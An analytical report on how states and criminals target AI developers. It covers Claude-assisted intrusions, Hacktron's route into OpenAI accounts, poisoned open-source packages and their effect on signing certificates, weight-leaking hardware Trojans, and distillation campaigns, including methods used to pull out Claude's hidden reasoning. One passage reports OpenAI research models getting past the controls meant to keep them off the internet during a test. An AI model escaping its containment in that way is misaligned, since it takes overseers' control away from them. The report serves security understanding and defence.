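The hackers mostly used free, standard security-testing tools and wrote software to connect them to Claude. Claude's results were unreliable. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its findings. Such errors waste the hackers' time, and acting on them may alert the victim. Models have improved a good deal since September 2025, so this attack is a poor guide to how often today's agents would make the same mistakes.

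Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but its report doesn't set out the evidence for this. Some security researchers were sceptical because Anthropic published no server addresses or other traces that outsiders could check. The company could read the requests, so it is well placed to describe what its own model did, but it has less evidence about who sent them. It also has commercial reasons to present its model as capable and its monitoring as effective.

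An unusually fast intruder is easier to spot. Claude made thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Both Anthropic and the victims could in principle have noticed that speed. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and closed accounts as it found them, so it presumably had a detailed record. Hackers who run a freely available model themselves, as UNC6508 has done, leave the model's developer no such record. A stolen copy of a leading model would give them a better agent with the same privacy.

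### Closing the gap in skill

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that people in these operations often oversaw the hacking and no longer did it by hand. CyberScoop reports that the Russian-aligned campaign hit more than 20 organisations, and that a group of Chinese undergraduates used Claude to produce attacks on software flaws at scale. Anthropic claims more broadly that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

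That may be true of skill, but a state has other advantages. It can wait a year for a result, pay people to travel, intercept traffic and protect its hackers from prosecution. The claim is also based only on the misuse Anthropic can see, which is misuse of its own models. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent, or about 54 accounts, had used it to spread inside a network they had already entered, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm adds that more sophisticated hackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic is watching, so the most capable state groups could be missing from both studies.

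### Artex and the US agencies

Hackers can start using Artex, which American officials connected in December 2026 to break-ins at several government agencies, without help from a company like Anthropic. A Chinese engineer released the tool in the summer of 2026 for defending networks, and hackers adapted it. Constantin (2026) explains in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that it uses AI agents to automate steps that people used to carry out, and typically launches many attacks on known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. It has no model of its own and relies on outside ones. Its developer took the public code down in October, but copies still circulate.

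Officials think China-linked hackers are most likely behind the breaches of systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Some officials and experts also think it likely that the hackers used Artex against the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database used by police across the country. The same officials believe AI let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. It isn't clear how serious any of the intrusions were. The Straits Times reported that the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups use Artex, which supports the officials' suspicion, but its code was public, so anyone could use it.

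All the reported victims are government bodies, and no AI developer has said that Artex was used against it. But the tool affects every organisation that is slow to install updates. If a company takes 14 days to install a fix, and attackers need ten days after the fix appears to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for four days. If agents cut the attackers' ten days to one, the company is exposed for 13 days, which roughly triples its risk even though it installs fixes as quickly as before.

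Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said, "You can move very, very fast, but you're trading off on stealth." A tool that tries every known attack on a network is easy to detect, but it would suit a group that wants to hit many agencies at once. Hackers who hope to stay in a network for 393 days would probably be more careful.

### How Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI

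The clearest public demonstration of an attack on an AI developer came from Hacktron, a small security company, not a state. In July 2026 three of its researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), published under their online names, describes the attack.

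The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse software. OpenAI staff and customers could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the researchers suspected that it might give them a way further into OpenAI's systems. On 23 July they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the software that Discourse used to process uploaded images. The model found a flaw in a shared image library. The library's maintainers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but the forum's servers ran a version without the change.

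*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 couldn't turn the flaw into a working attack, but that the researchers built one overnight with Claude Opus 5 after Anthropic released it. By 25 July they controlled the help forum's server, where they found users' sign-in tokens. OpenAI had given these tokens too much access, so a token from the forum also opened its owner's account on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

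Some of the owners were OpenAI employees, and employees had connected Codex to internal services. Through one employee's account, the researchers could reach OpenAI's shared code repository. They proposed a harmless change to a document as proof and stopped, less than 72 hours after finding the flaw. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after their first report and said its review had found "limited reads" of information about private code, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

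This was only partly an authorised test, though some reports describe it as one. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw in its login system, but said that its reward programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. A help forum contains little worth stealing, so it was easy to treat as unimportant, but the login system connected it to accounts that led to internal code. The attack only required that an employee had signed in to the company's own forum, whereas a phishing email would have had to fool them.

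The wider project, which also found flaws in Slack, Zoom and Meta's systems, took three people two months and cost under $3,000 in AI use, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. The researchers say the OpenAI part took an agent a few days and people a few hours of work. The AI cost is within RAND's budget for OC2, a lone professional, and far below that of a state operation. But the hours don't include the work behind the researchers' extensive expertise. They had examined Discourse before, had studied how OpenAI's services fit together and knew which part of the software to point Claude at. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* notes that the test doesn't establish that Claude could break into a well-defended company by itself.

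They also had a special version of Claude that Anthropic gives to approved security professionals. The approval requirement is a limited barrier, since the security firm ThreatDown found people selling illicit access to accounts of this kind for as little as $800.

Agents have got past some of OpenAI's defences without outside experts to guide them. OpenAI disclosed in August that, during an internal test of their hacking ability, several of its research models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They reached parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An outside attacker would have had a harder task, because the models ran with reduced safeguards and started inside OpenAI.

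The Hacktron test doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed a hostile intruder, because the researchers reported the forum break-in before they opened an employee's account. A state group would have stayed quiet and read as much as it could before the tokens expired. OpenAI afterwards moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". He didn't say how long the issues had existed or whether anyone had exploited them.

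## Compromised software and suppliers

Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI through an existing flaw in other people's software. Attackers can also create the weakness themselves, by hiding malicious code in a program that the target would install anyway. AI developers are exposed to these supply-chain attacks because they write only a small part of the software they run. Much of the rest comes from open-source packages, bundles of ready-made code that anyone can download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Most packages need other packages, so a developer who requests 50 may end up installing a thousand. Some of the most widely used packages depend on one or two volunteers, called maintainers.

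Automated build systems do much of the installing unattended. They fetch the packages, then assemble, test and release a product, often many times a day. They need powerful credentials, such as passwords for the company's code and the keys that mark a program as genuine. Malicious code that gets into a build may therefore be able to reach those credentials.

Developers also share secrets with outside companies. Data contractors see what a developer wants its next model to learn, and selected customers try models that nobody else can use. The developer has little control over how well these companies protect this information.

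### How a poisoned package reaches a company's secrets

The recent attacks on open-source software followed much the same course.

| Stage | What happens | What someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a project | The attacker steals a maintainer's login or a password from the project's release system | A changed contact address or a login from a new device |
| Publishing | The attacker releases a new version, often the genuine program plus one extra package that holds the malicious code | A release that doesn't match the project's public code |
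| Installation | Companies' computers fetch the newest version, and its set-up program runs automatically | A connection to an unfamiliar server during a routine build |
| Collection | The malicious code looks for credentials or waits for instructions | A program reading files it has no need for |
| Use | The attacker logs in to the company's systems, or poisons packages that the company itself publishes | Logins and releases that no employee made |

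The victim doesn't have to make a mistake at the moment of attack, and may never have heard of the package. But the attack only reaches computers that install the bad version while it is online. Suppose that version is online for three hours, and a build job always installs the newest version of everything. If the job runs once a day at a random time, it has about a one-in-eight chance of installing the bad version, and if it runs every hour, it is certain to. The companies that build software most often are therefore the most exposed, and AI developers are among them.

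### The Axios attack

On 31 March 2026 hackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. The release lines they chose usually have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Google's account of the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026).

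The hackers had begun targeting the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, about two weeks earlier. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his account. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace that carried the company's branding. Its channels shared LinkedIn posts, and its members included what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers. The hackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that a group of people appeared to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, a trojan that gave the hackers control of the machine and access to his npm account.

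Alex Engler saw through his impostor partly by asking other people in his field. Saayman's attackers had apparently supplied the other people too.

The first bad version, published at 00:21 UTC, required an extra package that installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. The backdoor could list files and run further programs, and its installer tried to delete itself afterwards. Users spotted the problem at about 01:00 and reported it on the project's public page, but the hackers used the account they had taken over to delete the reports. Another member of the project raised the alarm again at 01:38 and contacted npm, which removed the bad versions at 03:15, about three hours after the first one appeared.

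At the usual rate, people would have downloaded the more popular release line about 1.8 million times in three hours. Many of them would have received older, harmless versions because their projects request a specific version, which OpenAI's did not.

### OpenAI's signing certificate

OpenAI signs its Mac applications with a digital certificate so that a customer's computer can check that they come from the company. Apple also scans signed programs for malware and approves them, a step it calls notarisation. OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated job used in signing had downloaded and run the poisoned version of Axios. The job had access to the certificate and notarisation credentials for ChatGPT's desktop application, the Codex app, Codex's command-line version and the Atlas browser.

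A thief with both might have been able to release a fake ChatGPT that Macs accepted as genuine. That could be more useful to an intelligence service than one employee's password, because the service could then get into the computers of any customers it persuaded to install the app.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the code ran and when the job received the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, hired an outside forensics firm and worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old one. It checked past notarisations and found nothing unexpected, and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or altered its software. Mac users had until 8 May to update.

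Two settings had let the bad version in. The job referred to one of its components by a movable label, which can be pointed at new code, instead of by the unique fingerprint of one version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a version that was at most three hours old. These ordinary oversights made one of the company's more sensitive processes depend on a volunteer's judgement in a Teams meeting.

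### Two names for North Korean hackers

Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea that has been active since at least 2018. Larsen and colleagues based this on the backdoor, which was an updated version of one the group had used before, and on a connection to the hackers' server from a VPN machine the group had also used. They did not state how confident they were in the attribution.

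On 17 June, hackers attacked Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, in much the same way. They took over a maintainer's account that could publish all of the project's packages and used it to release poisoned versions of 141 of them within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Each poisoned version required an extra package with a name similar to that of a popular date-handling library. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, which it calls a North Korean state actor, and says the same group carried out the Axios attack.

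Sapphire Sleet and UNC1069 are names that two security companies use for overlapping sets of activity. Each company groups the intrusions it has seen itself, so the boundaries seldom match exactly. Google uses "UNC", short for "uncategorised", for activity it hasn't yet tied to an established group.

The technical details support the view that the same hackers were behind both attacks. In each case, the hackers put a first version of the extra package online about 18 hours before the attack. Both backdoors identified themselves to their servers as Internet Explorer 8, a browser from 2009, and on Windows both restarted through an entry called "MicrosoftUpdate". Google had published both of these backdoor details in March, so an imitator could have copied them by June. But Microsoft also found that the Mastra hackers used servers and tools from Sapphire Sleet's other campaigns, which are harder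 to imitate.

Microsoft noticed the Mastra attack because someone had published a new version by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address, when the project normally used an automated release system. The project's public code showed no corresponding change. Microsoft's monitoring detected the malicious package six minutes after it appeared.

The malicious code searched browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, which fits North Korea's long record of stealing cryptocurrency to fund the state. It also copied browsing history and listed the programs on each computer, including security products. The hackers then installed a second backdoor on computers they considered valuable and controlled them manually. Microsoft named no AI developer among the victims, but the hackers could use the same selection process for espionage, looking for an AI developer's staff as easily as for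 people with cryptocurrency.

### TeamPCP, LiteLLM and Mercor

Criminals have got closer to AI developers' secrets through compromised software and suppliers than any publicly identified state has. The group responsible calls itself TeamPCP, and Google tracks it as UNC6780. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that TeamPCP was using compromised AI software to get into wider networks, where it tried to deploy ransomware and extort the owners.

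In March TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, used Trivy in its build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's own account, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they think the compromised scanner exposed the passwords for releasing new versions. The build system ran the newest available Trivy, and all the steps of a build shared one environment, which held those passwords. On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.

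The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's main public source code, so a customer who read that source code carefully would not have found it. The project has since begun separating its build steps and replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones.

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told *Fortune* that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though researchers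 at the security company Wiz said TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach linked to LiteLLM. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed the methods several developers use to train their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor had not confirmed what the attackers took.

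A data contractor is an attractive target for a state that wants to build its own models. The contractor's files may contain expert-written questions, worked answers and grading rules. They could also show which skills a developer is paying to improve, and one contractor may hold such material for several competing developers.

### TanStack, OpenAI again and Mistral

On 11 May a worm, a program that spreads by itself, began moving through open-source packages, starting with TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had exploited weaknesses in the project's automated release system and taken a token from it while it was running. If the malicious versions were released through that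 system, the check that exposed the Mastra attack would have missed them, because it looked for releases made by hand.

The worm reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used those computers to get into some of the company's internal code repositories and took a limited amount of credential material. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, Mac, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced the certificates for the second time in about six weeks. It reported no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen credentials, and said the attackers had taken no other information or code.

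After the Axios attack, OpenAI had decided to make its computers refuse very new packages. It was introducing the change in stages, and it lost credentials because the two employees' computers didn't have the new setting yet.

Waiting before installing new versions is an easy and effective defence against this sort of attack. A one-day wait would have kept out the poisoned versions of Axios and LiteLLM. Waiting works even if no other company is infected first, because security firms scan new packages automatically. But it delays genuine fixes, which matters more now that AI agents may help attackers exploit a flaw within a day of its fix. A company can let urgent security fixes through immediately, though an attacker could then label a poisoned version as an urgent fix.

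The worm also infected a Mistral developer's computer, and malicious versions of Mistral's software appeared on npm and PyPI. Customers install these packages to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version collected credentials from customers' Linux computers. Both stayed online for a few hours. Mistral (2026) concluded that the attack had not affected its wider infrastructure.

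TeamPCP then offered five gigabytes of what it called Mistral's internal code to a single buyer for $25,000, and threatened to leak it if no one bought it. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported the group's claim that the files included code for training, testing and running models. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said the data did not come from its core repositories and that its research environments were unaffected. In September someone again offered Mistral code for sale. The company denied a new breach, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the files looked much like those from May.

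The low price may mean that the code was worth little, or that the sellers couldn't judge its value. It is also far less than a useful technique could save a well-funded developer. If the files contained one that made training 1 per cent more efficient, it would be worth about $1 million to a developer spending $100 million on a training run. A state could have bought the files through an intermediary without hacking anyone, and if the sale was exclusive, outsiders would be unable to identify the buyer.

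### What a state could do with these methods

The evidence suggests that TeamPCP is after money. However, according to *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain*, by the security company Dream, some of the group's malicious code installed a backdoor on most systems but wiped those it identified as Iranian. Dream also notes that Trivy and another compromised project, Checkmarx, come from Israeli companies. It leaves open whether the wiping reflects the group's own politics, a relationship with a state or provocation. A group working for Israel would have had little reason to compromise Israeli products, and one working for Iran would be unlikely to wipe Iranian computers, so provocation or personal politics seems at least as likely as state direction.

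States have used the same route for espionage. In the SolarWinds operation, the intruders hid a backdoor in a routine update that as many as 18,000 organisations installed. From these, they chose only about a hundred companies and nine American government agencies to penetrate further.

A more patient attacker can try to become a maintainer instead of tricking one. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and gained permission to release new versions. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was investigating why logins had become about half a second slower when he found the backdoor, before it had spread widely. Many researchers suspect a state because of the time and care involved, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

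The 2026 attacks were hasty and conspicuous compared with these operations. When an attacker poisons a package with 100 million weekly downloads, someone will almost certainly notice within hours. Thieves who want to empty wallets quickly can accept that, but a state interested in one AI developer would have reason to compromise less widely used software and keep the malicious code inactive on other companies' computers. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous attacks.

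States may also use credentials that criminals have already collected, since they sometimes buy access from criminals. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after the attacks in March. Replacing a stolen password makes the copy useless, but the owner first has to know it was stolen.

What an attacker would get from an AI developer depends on which machine runs the malicious code. Build systems and engineers' computers usually give access to source code, which contains many algorithmic insights in usable form. Model weights are more likely to be on other, better-guarded systems, so an attacker would need to move further into the network and then copy out terabytes of data. OpenAI's two incidents are consistent with this. They exposed certificates and a few credentials but, as far as the company could tell, no model.

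### Contractors and the Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, while withholding it from the public. Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord group were using it on the day Anthropic announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, and guessed where the model was located online.

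If the account is right and the Mercor data came from the LiteLLM breach, a compromised security scanner led within weeks to the unauthorised use of a restricted AI model. Each theft provided information that made the next one easier, though nobody planned the whole sequence. Anthropic controlled neither the scanner nor Mercor's systems.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim that it had access is fairly well supported. Its members collected information about unreleased models and, according to the report, hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks. They could send requests to the model but had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of effects beyond the contractor's environment.

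David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His first point is persuasive, but the second is a guess, because the Discord group had help from an insider at a contractor and no public evidence shows that a state had the same help. Still, the case shows that a state wouldn't have needed to break into Anthropic to use the model, and that recruiting one employee of a contractor might have been enough.

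Contractors are also harder to supervise than staff. An AI developer can vet its own employees and monitor their computers, but a contractor's employees work under another company's rules and may serve several clients at once. UNC5221's break-ins at outsourcing firms suggest that state hackers already know the value of such companies.

### Tampered hardware

An attacker can in principle tamper with a chip or server as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM. RAND's experts judged that attackers at every level, from amateurs (OC1) upwards, could carry out software supply-chain attacks, but that the less capable levels could not carry out hardware ones. This is mostly because hardware is harder to reach. Anyone can publish a software package for free, and a stolen login is enough to poison a popular one. To tamper with hardware, an attacker has to reach a design office, a factory or a shipment, and can't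 easily correct a mistake once the equipment has left.

Leading intelligence services can tamper with equipment before it reaches a customer. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described how the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed hidden devices and sent it on. Altering equipment in transit affects only the chosen customer and doesn't require the manufacturer's cooperation.

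The most ambitious version is a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip's circuits. In 2025 Valentin Barbaza and colleagues at Sorbonne University demonstrated one that leaks a model's weights by radio from wireless devices that run AI models on their own chips. The added circuit hides pieces of the weights in the signals the device sends during normal use, and a nearby receiver collects the pieces and gradually reassembles the model. The team tested the method on four models and had to correct for reception errors, which would otherwise make the rebuilt model less accurate.

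The demonstration shows that a chip can leak a model without anyone breaking into the network, and that the owner might see only ordinary radio traffic. It is much weaker evidence about the models that states want most. The attacker has to get the altered chip into the device and keep a receiver within range. AI chips in data centres usually communicate through cables and have no radio transmitter. A leading model is also far larger than one that fits on a small wireless device. Even at a million bits a second, which would be fast for a hidden signal, sending two terabytes would take about six months. One copy of such a model is also spread over several chips, so an attacker would need to tamper with enough of them to collect every part.

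## Copying a model's abilities through its public interface

A rival can learn from a model by getting an account, asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, doesn't require a tampered chip, a break-in or a recruited employee.

AI developers routinely distil their own models, training a small model on a large one's answers, because the small model is cheaper to run. The dispute is over secretly distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's rules. American developers and security agencies accuse a series of Chinese companies of this, but the Chinese government's role is much less clear.

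### From questions to a new model

The copier usually starts with its own model, already trained on ordinary text, and picks abilities to improve, such as writing software. It then writes questions that exercise those abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which asks for an expert data analyst's conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a request is unremarkable until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

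The copier saves the model's answers and, where possible, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. It then removes wrong or repetitive material and tidies the rest. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude for this cleaning too, and processed 770,609 exchanges this way in ten days in June 2026.

In one method, the student model learns to predict the teacher model's text, much as it would learn from any other text. In a second, reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. The teacher can write the tasks or award the scores, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. A grade can be a few words long, so the amount of text a copier collects is a poor guide to how much its model learned.

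Because a model's reasoning is such good training material, developers often show customers only a summary of it. Anthropic describes several attempts to get Claude's full reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning into the answer. Another company told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its reasoning, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek found a way to convert that reference back into the reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning between models.

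### What the student learns

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports large gains from training Llama-3.2-3B, a small model anyone can download, on reasoning from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on a test of primary-school maths problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and answers alone raised the score to only 3.4 per cent.

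Those figures probably overstate the gains from distillation. The untrained model scored under 1 per cent, which suggests that it seldom gave an answer the test could mark and that part of the gain came from learning to work through a problem at all. Meta's instruction-trained version of the same model does better than any of the distilled ones. On a harder set of competition problems, the student reached 12 to 16 per cent with reasoning and 11 per cent without it, a much smaller difference.

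Reasoning seems to matter most for tasks the student didn't practise. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), researchers trained four small models to answer questions by combining several passages of text. For all four, training on answers alone worked better than training on the teacher's original reasoning when the test used the kind of question they had practised, but the reasoning worked better on a second, related test. A copier who wants a narrow skill may therefore need only the answers, while one who wants a generally better model has more reason to seek the reasoning.

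A stronger teacher is not always better, because small models can struggle to follow the reasoning of much more capable ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a way to measure this by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. The copier can partly get around the problem by rewriting the reasoning to suit the student. In *Beyond the Answer*, rewritten reasoning worked better than both the original reasoning and bare answers for every model.

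These experiments used students far smaller than the models that Chinese companies are accused of improving, so the percentages don't apply to those models. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The White House has reason to stress the danger, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that the copies don't replicate the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

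### How this differs from stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities they never thought to ask about, while distillation produces only an imitation shaped by the distiller's questions. The distiller still needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from, and doesn't learn the original model's architecture or training methods. The developer can also close the distiller's accounts.

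On the other hand, the distiller needs no access to the developer's internal systems, because it collects what it copies from the ordinary answers that customers receive. It can also switch to newer models as the developer releases them. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was running a campaign, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

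The data costs much less than original research. For example, 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would cost about $3.8 million, or roughly 2 per cent of Gemini Ultra's training cost, though long questions could add a good deal. The distiller must also pay for its own training, so it saves most on the research and trial runs it can skip.

A copied model doesn't reliably inherit the original's refusals along with its abilities. Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer, which is plausible because a copier has no need to collect refusals, though the copier could add its own safeguards. Anthropic also says a distilled model can help produce dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, but it hasn't published its evidence for this.

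### The accusations and their numbers

American complaints began soon after DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025, when OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The State Department later named the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

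Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February report | Exchanges in its September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
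| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – |

The rows cover such different periods that they are hard to compare. At its July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in a little over four hours. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

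Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter, which Freifeld (2026) describes in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In that letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September count overlaps with this one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day for eight weeks. That is possible, because Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June.

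At that peak, the requests came from more than 3,500 accounts, so each account averaged at most about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. People don't use a chatbot like that, though a company's software might.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, and its February account gives some of the reasons. Metadata from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This is more evidence than Anthropic published about the hacking campaign of September 2025. But Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports the chip export controls that it says distillation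 undermines.

Anthropic says some of the exchanges began as requests from the Chinese companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi, and saved part of the traffic for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi is accused of replaying its users' saved sessions through Claude, including names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. If these accusations are right, the Chinese companies' customers were victims too.

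### Transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies get it through resellers known as *transfer stations*. These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities, disposable email addresses and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Their software forwards each customer's request through whichever account is available. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

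Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against such a network. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This makes attribution harder, because an account may belong to a reseller with many customers, and investigators have to work out which company sent each request.

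The companies also spread requests over several routes to the same model, which can include the developer's own API, cloud companies that host the model, and services that give customers access to many models at once. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes systems that strip identifying details from requests and switch automatically to another route when one closes. Each provider sees only its own portion of the requests, which may look like the traffic of an ordinary large customer.

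Many resellers also record their customers' conversations with the model without telling them, and sell the transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. That service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it exists to collect training data. A company that buys transcripts sends the developer no requests, so the developer has no account to trace to it.

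### Checking the joint advisory

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the six develop models. The advisory is the American government's most detailed account of this copying, but parts of it are unsound.

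The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models came out.

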